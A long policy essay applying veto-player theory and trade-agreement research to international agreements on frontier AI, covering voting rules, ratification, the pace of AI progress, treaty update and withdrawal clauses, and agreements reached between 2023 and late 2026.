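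Tsebelis tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with few veto players passed significant laws more often, especially compared with countries whose veto players held very different positions. Countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, but few of them were significant. The many declarations and few binding duties on AI resemble that pattern, although this doesn't show that vetoes are the cause.

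### Cohesion and voting rules

A veto player can be a single leader or a group, such as a legislature, a party or a bloc of states. A group's cohesion affects what it will accept, but the direction of the effect depends on its voting rule. Suppose a bloc of five states has to approve any change from the status quo of 1.

| What the five members want | Accepted by three of five | Accepted by four of five | Accepted by all five |
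|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| 1.5, 2, 5, 8 and 9 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |

With a simple majority, the middle member decides, and in both blocs that member prefers 5. With a qualified majority (any threshold above half), the cohesive bloc can accept far more agreements than the other bloc. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, derives the same result for negotiations over several issues at once.

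Under simple majority, however, cohesion narrows what a group will accept once there is more than one issue. Suppose a legislature has three equal parties, and current rules stand at 5 on testing and 5 on inspections. If all three parties want exactly that, they reject every change. Now suppose the first party wants 5 on testing and 9 on inspections, the second wants 1 and 5, and the third wants 9 and 1. The averages are still 5 and 5, but the first two parties can agree to loosen testing to 4 and tighten inspections to 6. Each moves one point away from what it wants on the issue where it was satisfied, and one point closer on the issue where it was four points away. Both are better off if narrowing a large gap by a point matters more to them than opening a one-point gap elsewhere.

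This is why Tsebelis lists cohesion among the obstacles to change. Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, summarise him as finding that policy making gets harder as coherence declines, but then quote him writing the opposite. Their summary would be right for groups that need a qualified majority.

Even a cohesive bargaining bloc can block an agreement more easily than it can create one. If it has a veto, it can stop a text on its own, but a new rule also needs everyone else's consent. If the bloc wants 9 but a government outside it wants 2 and won't accept more than 3, the rule can't go above 3, however united the bloc is.

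Changing the voting rule may achieve more than changing the membership. European Community governments decided by unanimity in practice until 1987, when the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting. After that, no single government was a veto player. Tsebelis credits the change with hundreds of pieces of legislation and the completion of the single market within five years. An AI body might likewise let a qualified majority update technical tests while keeping unanimity for new duties.

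A voting rule can also be harder to meet than it looks. If a body needs a majority of all its members and a third of them stay away, more than three quarters of those present must vote in favour. A member that always votes no has a similar effect. In a body of six that needs four votes, four of the other five must vote in favour.

### Ratification as a second round of vetoes

Governments that have agreed with one another often need consent at home. Mansfield and colleagues model this as a second stage, in which a domestic veto player can accept or reject a text but not amend it. In their model, two governments that want 6 and 8 on the scale above would settle on 6. If the first government's legislature wants 3, it will reject anything above 5, so the governments will settle on 5. If the legislature wants 1, no agreement is possible. A legislature that wants 7 makes no difference, because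 it can't force its own government to ask for more.

A domestic veto player differs from an additional country because the legislature in this model only votes on the proposal, whereas another country helps write it.

Ratification need not involve a formal vote. A legislature that must change a law to put an agreement into effect has a veto over it, and a dictator may need the support of the military or local leaders. The executive can try to win over a reluctant group by offering it something in return, but can't give away more than it gains. An executive that gains 10 from an agreement could give 4 each to two groups, but not to three.

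The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's position, so negotiators never sign a text that then fails at ratification. Vetoes instead lead them to agree on a weaker text or none at all. Real negotiators know less, so a signed agreement can still stall. The United States and several Central American countries signed a free trade agreement in 2004, but by early 2006 some of them had not ratified it, and a presidential candidate in Costa Rica was threatening to block it.

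Mansfield and colleagues tested the model on 194 countries between 1950 and 1999 and found that countries with more veto players were significantly less likely to enter preferential trade agreements, which give members better access to one another's markets. *Votes, Vetoes, and Preferential Trading Agreements* (Mansfield and Milner, 2010) extended the data to 2005 and looked at ratification. It measured veto players with an index from 0 to 1, which rises when branches of government are outside the executive's control, especially if other parties hold them.

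A country at the 10th percentile of that index was about 35% more likely than one at the 90th to ratify an agreement with a given partner in a given year. The effect was larger in comparisons of each pair of countries with itself over time, so fixed differences between countries don't explain it. Few pairs ratify an agreement in any one year, so this is an increase on a small probability.

Democracies were about 55% more likely than autocracies to ratify trade agreements, even though they tend to have more veto players. Mansfield and Milner argue that elected leaders use these agreements to reassure voters that they are not giving in to special interests. An elected government might similarly sign an AI agreement to show voters that it is not simply doing what developers want.

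A simulation by Mansfield and colleagues helps to reconcile these results with the lesson that positions matter more than numbers. They created 500 imaginary countries with one to six veto players each, gave every player a random position, and formed more than 124,000 pairs of countries. Pairs with more veto players still reached fewer agreements. Each additional player makes it more likely that at least one is reluctant, so the number of players is a useful guide when nobody knows their positions. Negotiators who know the positions should rely on them instead.

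The index measures positions least well, because it records which party controls each branch but not that party's views on trade. Ganghof (2003) notes that explanations based on vetoes are plausible from the start, because veto power is a fact of political life. That makes it easy to blame a veto after talks have failed. Testing such an explanation requires evidence of what each player wanted beforehand.

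Ratification is also a poor measure of what an agreement achieves, because counting ratified agreements would score a demanding AI treaty the same as an empty one. In *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, Elsig and Allee (2017) found that veto players may accept an agreement but systematically shape what it includes and leaves out.

### When a domestic veto helps a negotiator

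A legislature that is hard to satisfy can help a government, just as a strict mandate helps a bloc's negotiator. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose a government that wants 8 makes a final offer to one that wants 4 but will accept up to 7. It will offer 7. If the second government has a legislature that wants 3 and rejects anything above 5, the offer falls to 5, which the second government much prefers.

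Like a bloc's mandate, a reluctant legislature can pull the agreement only towards the status quo, although a government that wants strict rules could use one to demand something else, such as money or chips. This leverage works only if the other side believes that the legislature would reject the deal. If both governments have demanding legislatures, and one refuses anything above 5 while the other refuses anything below 6, no deal is possible.

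Mansfield and Milner add that a foreign government is likely to want the concessions that domestic veto players most oppose. The more veto players there are, the more exemptions they demand and the less the other side can gain. Because Mansfield and Milner's data show fewer agreements where there are many veto players, any improvement in terms must be weighed against a greater risk of no agreement.

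### Who can stop an agreement on frontier AI

A state outside a signatory coalition has no formal veto, but it may be able to make the agreement useless by staying out. The table separates these two kinds of power.

| Actor | Formal veto | Power without a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that host developers | Over their own membership | Letting developers carry on outside the agreement |
| Chip-supply states | Over their own membership and export licences | Supplying outsiders, or withholding sales records from inspectors |
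| Legislatures | Over ratification and new laws | Refusing to pay for inspections |
| Developers | Over texts they sign themselves | Lobbying, or moving work abroad |
| Technical staff | None | Refusing the work, or resigning |

The leverage a state gains by threatening to stay out of an agreement depends on its share of the activity. Suppose an agreement would cut the risk from every developer it covers by 80%, and risk is proportional to activity. If a state with half the activity stays out, the total cut is only 40%. The others would do better to accept a weaker rule that brings that state in, as long as it still cuts total risk by more than 40%. If a state with 5% of the activity stays out, the others still achieve a 76% cut, so they should concede very little to it. This calculation understates the leverage of small states if a single developer could cause a catastrophe.

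In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that most international agreements would be a farce without the United States, whose government has rejected global AI rules. The United States hosts most frontier developers and controls a major part of the supply chain for computing power. Leicht thinks middle powers have no leverage over the United States or China. That seems too strong for states whose companies supply essential chip-making equipment, because tracking new chips would require their help. Those states could obstruct an agreement even if they host no frontier developers, though they would risk US retaliation.

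In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so if all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat it. Most significant legislation needs 60 Senate votes, because a minority can otherwise delay a bill indefinitely. A president can avoid the treaty vote by signing a declaration that needs no ratification. Domestic legislatures, as well as disagreement between governments, may therefore help explain why nonbinding AI texts are popular.

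Mansfield and Milner assume that companies influence trade agreements through governments and parties, whose positions already reflect lobbying, so a developer would not count as a separate veto player. This assumption fits AI less well, since developers can sign agreements themselves, within the limits of antitrust law, and governments may need their technical cooperation. Even then, a developer can narrow the range of possible agreements only if it wants weaker rules than its government does and the government is unwilling to overrule it.

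### Technical staff as veto players

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied Tsebelis's theory to the people who build AI. He examined military work in the United States, especially on weapons that select and kill targets autonomously. The AI community generally did not do this research, though the government and some company managers wanted it to. Belfield treated the government, management and employees as three veto players, and suggested that the government and management had thought they were the only two.

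Belfield's best example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Google's involvement became public in March 2018, and 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. He attributes such successes to a shared culture and to the scarcity of people with the right skills. Estimates of the worldwide talent pool at the time ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

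Belfield expected the situation to stay largely unchanged, but he was unsure whether skilled staff would remain scarce and united. His evidence ends in 2019, and neither condition is permanent. Employees have a veto only in a loose sense, because nobody has to ask for their consent, and if one company withdraws, the government can look for another with more willing staff.

In Belfield's case, employees were defending a status quo of restraint, whereas in frontier AI the status quo is rapid development. Employees, like a cohesive bloc, are better able to block changes than to secure new agreements. They may slow their own company by refusing to work on a dangerous model, but they cannot make governments adopt a limit.

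### Many members but few vetoes

A coalition can have many members but few veto players. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's technical governance team published as a draft in November 2025, aims for worldwide participation, but the Executive Council that governs the agreement starts with only the United States and China. Each can veto the Council's decisions except where the rules let one of them act alone.

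The council could expand to include other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. If decisions still had to be unanimous, a new member more reluctant than both the United States and China would reduce the room for agreement, while one whose position lay between theirs would not. Majority voting would avoid that problem, but both founders would probably refuse it because either could then lose a vote about its own developers.

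The vetoes would matter most when the rules needed updating. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The draft restricts the research behind this trend, but if the trend continued, the limits would have to fall to a ninth of their original values after two years to keep capability capped at the same level.

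Suppose the agreement starts at 5 on the scale of strictness, and the two council members want 4 and 6. Neither can change it. As training methods improve, the same limit allows more capable models, so the agreement becomes less strict without anyone voting for it. Once it falls below 4, both members want to tighten it, and at 3 they could agree on anything up to 5. The deadlock therefore lasts until the rule is too weak even for the more reluctant member, and the delay could be dangerous.

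States without a seat on the council would still have the power to stay out. MIRI estimates that if the United States and China both stopped without global enforcement, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Other states could therefore do little to undermine the agreement at first, but much more later. To weaken that power, the draft offers members security and access to AI infrastructure, and provides for export controls and sanctions against states that refuse to join. If those measures failed, members could take other steps to disrupt a dangerous project. A state without a vote might then comply out of fear, despite having had little say in the rules.

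## How the speed of AI progress affects negotiation

A limit on AI that members cannot agree to update gets weaker as training methods improve. How much this matters depends on how fast the technology changes and how fast governments can make or revise an agreement. A small coalition may be able to negotiate faster than a large one.

### How long agreements take

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, found that talks on 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009 lasted 28 months on average. Their estimates imply that doubling the number of countries lowers the chance of finishing in any given month by about 36%. Talks between countries from different regions were about half as likely to finish in a given month as talks within one region. After accounting for the number of countries, talks that involved an existing bloc were not clearly faster or slower.

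This is good evidence that small groups negotiate faster, but not that they negotiate better. The sample contains only talks that ended in an agreement, so it can't show whether small groups fail less often, and a quick agreement may be shallow.

Moser and Rose also point to the world trade rounds, which grew longer as more countries took part. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took 6 months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. The rounds in between fit the pattern less well. The Torquay round of 1950–51 took 7 months with 38 participants, but the Dillon round a decade later took 22 months with 26. The later rounds also took up subjects harder than tariffs, which would have slowed them even if membership had stayed the same.

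Ratification adds further delay. Wüthrich's *Seeking Domestic Approval* (2020) studied 270 trade agreements concluded since 1990. Ratification took longer when there were more partner states or stricter formal requirements, but neither the number of veto players nor the depth of the agreement made a difference. Wüthrich suggests this is because negotiators already allow for ratification while bargaining. That fits the model in which domestic vetoes weaken a text instead of delaying it.

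The time environmental agreements take to enter into force varies just as much. The Paris Agreement took effect less than eleven months after governments adopted it in December 2015, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. Kyoto needed ratification by states that produced at least 55% of developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions, so after the United States refused, the others had to wait for Russia. An AI agreement that required a similar share of the world's computing power would let the United States delay it in the same way.

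### How fast AI changes

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long people needed. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months.

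If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold during a one-year negotiation and 64-fold during a two-year one. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but small differences in doubling time add up over a long negotiation.

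| Length of talks | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 4.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold | 8-fold | 7-fold |
| 2 years | 102-fold | 64-fold | 44-fold |
| 28 months (average in Moser and Rose) | 219-fold | 128-fold | 82-fold |

The horizons are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by about five months. If a treaty imposed new duties once models could do a month of human work, those duties might start five months too early or too late.

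An eightfold longer horizon doesn't make a model eight times as capable or dangerous. A particular danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, might appear early in that growth or not at all. The measure also works best for tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Newsroom America reported that METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require more judgement. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

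Progress may also be slower in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on OpenAI's use of its own models. He finds that the length of real research tasks the models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. If he is right, negotiators have more time than the table suggests before AI transforms the economy. They may not have more time to deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, where a program can often check whether an attempt has worked.

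Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so outsiders can't check those conclusions.

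Governments may also learn late that the pace has changed. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had not sped up. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's published estimate of its acceleration was at least 1.5x. That estimate later rose to 1.7x, and METR's figure reached 1.9x once it included unreleased models. A state that hosts a leading developer may know about a change in pace months before the states it is negotiating with.

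The gap between leaders and followers matters as much as the pace of progress. If the United States keeps the seven-month lead that Finke assumes, Chinese developers will match today's leading models before a one-year negotiation over them ends. Many of those developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run them, so people outside any agreement might by then be able to download equivalent models.

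### When power shifts during the talks

Rapid AI progress gives the side that expects to become stronger a reason to delay. The other side may want to settle quickly, but it has to consider whether its partner will still keep the bargain after becoming stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose two states could share 100 a year in benefits from AI. Without an agreement they race, which costs each of them 10 a year. If the leader races now, it can lock in 70 a year before costs and leave the follower with 30. If it signs an agreement instead, the follower will catch up within a year, and the two will then share the benefits equally.

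| Over ten years | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Race now | 600 | 200 |
| Sign now, share equally from the second year | At most 530 | At least 470 |
| Sign now and keep to a 65–35 split | 650 | 350 |

The leader gets at most 80 in the first year of an agreement, because the follower would rather race than accept less than 20. Both states prefer a 65–35 split to a race. But after a year the follower could get 40 by racing as an equal, so its promise to accept 35 is hard to believe. The leader therefore races, even though racing wastes 20 a year. If the leader can't lock in its advantage, the follower can wait, since an agreement signed a year later would give it at least 40 a year.

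It isn't clear whether the United States or China is gaining ground in AI. If American developers doubled their pace while Chinese developers continued at theirs, a seven-month American lead would grow to 19 months of Chinese progress within a year, and Washington would gain by waiting. If Chinese developers obtained more chips or copied American methods, Beijing could gain by waiting instead. When both governments expect their positions to improve, neither has much reason to sign an agreement soon.

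An AI agreement could reduce this problem by restricting what makes one side stronger. If both states stop training larger models, the follower can't catch up that way, and the 65–35 split can last. For this to work, the limit has to apply during the talks. A temporary freeze, or a pause by the developers themselves that both governments could check, would remove much of the gain from waiting. But the state that benefits from the freeze would have little reason to finish the talks, and even a freeze requires some trust in inspections.

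### Keeping the limits up to date

Governments can save time by settling the general duties in a treaty and leaving the numbers to be revised later. The Montreal Protocol does this for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Expert panels review the science, technology and costs at least every four years. Members can then tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all of them six months after formal notice, without new ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The original treaty required members to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries up to 1996.

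However, members need an amendment to cover a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty might face this problem more often. Members could quickly lower a limit on the computing power used for training, but they might need an amendment if most improvements began to come from the computing power models use while answering questions. Even during the six-month wait, horizons could grow almost threefold.

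A technical body could revise the limits faster if it didn't need a vote, but governments would have to let experts decide what their own developers may build. The United States and China are unlikely to give up that much control, though they might let experts choose the tests while retaining the power to decide how to act on the results.

Members could also agree on a schedule in advance, for example one that cuts the limit on computing power by two-thirds each year unless they vote to stop it. The rules would then keep tightening during a deadlock, rather than weakening as training methods improved. But if progress slowed, the limit would become stricter than anyone had intended, and a single member could block any attempt to relax it. A reluctant state would foresee this and might refuse to sign.

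### When to relax or end an agreement

States also need to know how strict limits might end. Finke's paper considers an agreement between NATO members and China to cap the computing power used for training. He judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- Accuracy: the condition should show whether the dangers have really fallen.
- Sovereignty: members should keep a plausible way out.
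- Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent: similar conditions should have worked before.

The order depends partly on the seven-month American lead. Finke argues that a larger lead would make it possible to give accuracy more weight, if the leading state cared most about reducing the risks. The table gives his ratings for some of the conditions he considers.

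| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

None of these conditions for lifting the limits rates high on both accuracy and verifiability. A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers could spend the final year preparing to train much larger models. Requiring a period without incidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the limits a reason to cause one. Progress in safety research is closest to what members care about, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough.

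Finke therefore recommends postponing that decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state that wanted the limits to lapse could bring that about by rejecting the proposals and then refusing an extension. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members might be enough instead, but the members would first have to agree on who belonged to it.

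Withdrawal clauses involve a similar trade-off. The table shows how much notice some earlier treaties require, and how much time horizons would grow in that period if they doubled every four months.

| Treaty | Notice | Growth during notice | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | 1.7-fold | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | 2.8-fold | United States |
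| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first 3 years | 8-fold | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after the first 4 years | 8-fold | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, after about 14 years | 64-fold | Japan |

Finke bases his four months' notice for withdrawal on construction times. He imagines an outsider that has bought enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre. Since the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

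A short notice period for withdrawal makes it safer to join an agreement but riskier to rely on the other members. Under the four-month rule, a state could prepare in secret, announce its withdrawal and start a large training run before the others had built anything. Inspections of data centres and records of chip sales would make secret preparation harder. A coalition with good inspections could therefore safely set a shorter notice period than one that relied on its members' promises.

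### Whether a crisis would help

Some researchers doubt that better clauses can overcome the present deadlock. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on governance may become possible only after a crisis. A disaster makes the status quo look worse, so governments may prefer proposals they had rejected. It can also give a few officials temporary authority to bypass the usual vetoes. But the opportunity passes as attention moves elsewhere.

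The three crises the report examines most closely had very different results. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already knew how to work together. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, although poorer countries had little say. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to such attacks, but few international rules followed because no international institution had the authority to act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization tried to coordinate governments, but they mostly acted independently.

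Of the cases Wilkinson and colleagues studied, only the financial crisis led to substantial international regulation. They chose the cases to show different kinds of response, so the cases don't show how often a crisis leads to an agreement. The financial crisis may also be a poor guide to AI. If an American company's model caused a disaster in China, the two governments might blame each other and race faster.

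Trade agreements provide some evidence of the terms states accept in turbulent times. *Tightening or loosening* finds that these agreements are deeper when uncertainty rises sharply during the talks, but not consistently more flexible. It attributes this to governments wanting to reassure companies that they are committed to open trade. AI developers might instead press for lighter rules after a disaster. But if AI agreements followed the same pattern, states would be firmly bound to terms they could not easily revise as the technology changed.

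Acting in haste makes this worse. Suppose a very large model carries out a damaging cyberattack, and governments respond within three months by banning all larger training runs. A year later, developers can build equally dangerous models with a third of the computing power. The ban no longer stops them, and the political pressure that led to it has gone.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing draft treaties in advance, in parts that governments can adopt separately, and giving national AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis. Drafts can go out of date, but rules on inspections, voting and withdrawal should last longer than limits on computing power. Governments could settle those rules in advance and leave technical experts to set the limits later. A small coalition could do much of this work without the United States or China, and could train inspectors and test their methods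 in its own data centres. If a crisis then made both countries willing to sign, they could adopt a tested system instead of having to design one in a few weeks.

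## What coalitions of states have agreed on frontier AI

By early December 2026, governments had reached at least eight agreements on advanced AI, in groups ranging from two states to several dozen. None limits how capable a model may become or lets foreign inspectors into a data centre, and governments have no tested inspection system to adopt yet. The agreements still allow a rough test of the claim about small, cohesive coalitions, because some brought together old partners and others rivals.

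### The agreements of 2023 and 2024

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks together and to meet again. An international group of scientists now publishes regular reports on AI safety, and governments have held further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. But the summits' focus has moved from catastrophic risks towards economic benefits and wider access to AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. The New Delhi Declaration a year later had about three times as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration but was no more binding.

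In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk without safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. China attended but did not sign. The promise was more specific than the one made by the Bletchley group, which included China. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds, so the ministers did not keep their promise. Most of the thresholds in use today are ones that developers set for themselves.

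The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union. Canada and Japan signed in 2025. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It exempts national security and does not restrict what developers may build. It takes effect only after five signatories ratify it.

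States that ratify the convention can choose how to apply it to private companies. The other parties weakened the text in this way as a compromise with governments, led by the United States, that wanted to leave companies out. President Biden's administration signed the convention but left office four months later, before ratifying it, and its successor rejects global rules on AI.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the best example of a small group that regularly works together. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. Its members run joint tests to check whether their methods give the same results, for instance when a model works in different languages or acts as an agent. The institutes can't stop a release or require a developer to give them access. The network survived the change of government in Washington,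 but in December 2025 it adopted a name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

### The Paris Declaration

Nearly two years after the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting on 9 November 2026 to announce the Paris Declaration. According to the French presidency's account, as summarised by Libnanews (2026), developers will disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Their evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results will go into a public directory. The presidency gave no timetable and mentioned no penalties.

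Libnanews counted seven companies among the declaration's supporters, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The version the Dutch government published lists nine, perhaps because the declaration stayed open to new supporters. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Finland took part, but Libnanews mentions nobody from the US or Chinese government. American developers therefore appear to have accepted commitments that their government did not.

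The directory is the most useful part. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish test results when they release a major model, so contributing would take them little extra work. But a shared directory would make it easier to see which developers had not tested for loss of control.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. This flexibility makes the declaration easy to join, but it also means a government could do very little monitoring and still claim to support it.

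### Ten countries and the AI supply chain

Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration as part of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to strengthen AI supply chains. At least six of the ten signatories, including Japan, South Korea and Israel, had signed the initiative's founding declaration eleven months earlier (VOA, 2026). Of the agreements reached in late 2026, this one comes closest to the kind of coalition favoured in the claim.

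The full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), does not limit frontier development at all. It has no clause on training, testing or releasing models. The signatories affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security, define the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, and resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover:

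- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in key sectors;
- cooperation across the supply chain;
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The declaration's closest passage to AI safety defines a technology as sensitive if its "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously threaten the participants' security. The definition is mainly aimed at keeping such technology from hostile outsiders. A member's own developer could lose control of a model without breaching the declaration. The group on security and resilience might address that danger, but the declaration does not require it to.

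The ten members promise little even on supply chains. They reaffirm cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so no state has to adopt another's export rules. They added a footnote explaining that "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence" for some of them, so they had apparently not agreed on what to call the technology.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who convened the meeting, pointed out that chip design, chip-making equipment and the ports that ship chips may all be in different countries. Many observers see the pact as a bloc that excludes China, the article adds, but a source familiar with the declaration told the newspaper that the text does not single out China.

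If the members did coordinate their export controls, they could slow frontier development in China without slowing their own developers. Coordination would still test their cohesion, because each member would give up sales to Chinese customers and could gain by quietly making an exception.

Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Netherlands would add the most to the coalition's leverage because it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

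### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls. Leaving them out kept the two countries' hardest dispute from blocking a narrow measure that might help both.

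Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry included both in its own eight-point list, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

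They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Their accounts of the two meetings overlap only partly.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | On the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | On the risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel (September) | Both sides will set one up | Both sides will set one up |
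| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording |
| Military AI (Shenzhen) | Humans must always be involved | Not in the written statement |
| Wider cooperation (Shenzhen) | Trump favours minimal safeguards and opposes global rules | The two countries should coordinate to prevent risks and keep AI under human control |

In a speech at the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him as calling it "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that need watching. He sounded more open to rules when he talked about Xi, telling Fox News that the two planned to work on "reasonable rules", according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde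 AI-regels*. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports that he told NBC they both saw minimal safeguards as a good thing, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

These remarks are compatible if Trump objects to rules that many countries write together but not to an understanding between two leaders. In that case, he might consider safety rules only in a coalition of two. But nothing he said in Shenzhen commits him to a particular rule.

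The account of the understanding on military AI comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. In one version he gave, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

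The two countries had a more precise precedent from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but it is vaguer and has weaker evidence behind it.

The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, VOA reported. In September the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Seven weeks later, public statements still left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China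 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting did not visibly change this. Before the trip, Bessent said the talks aimed to establish the channel and share good ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

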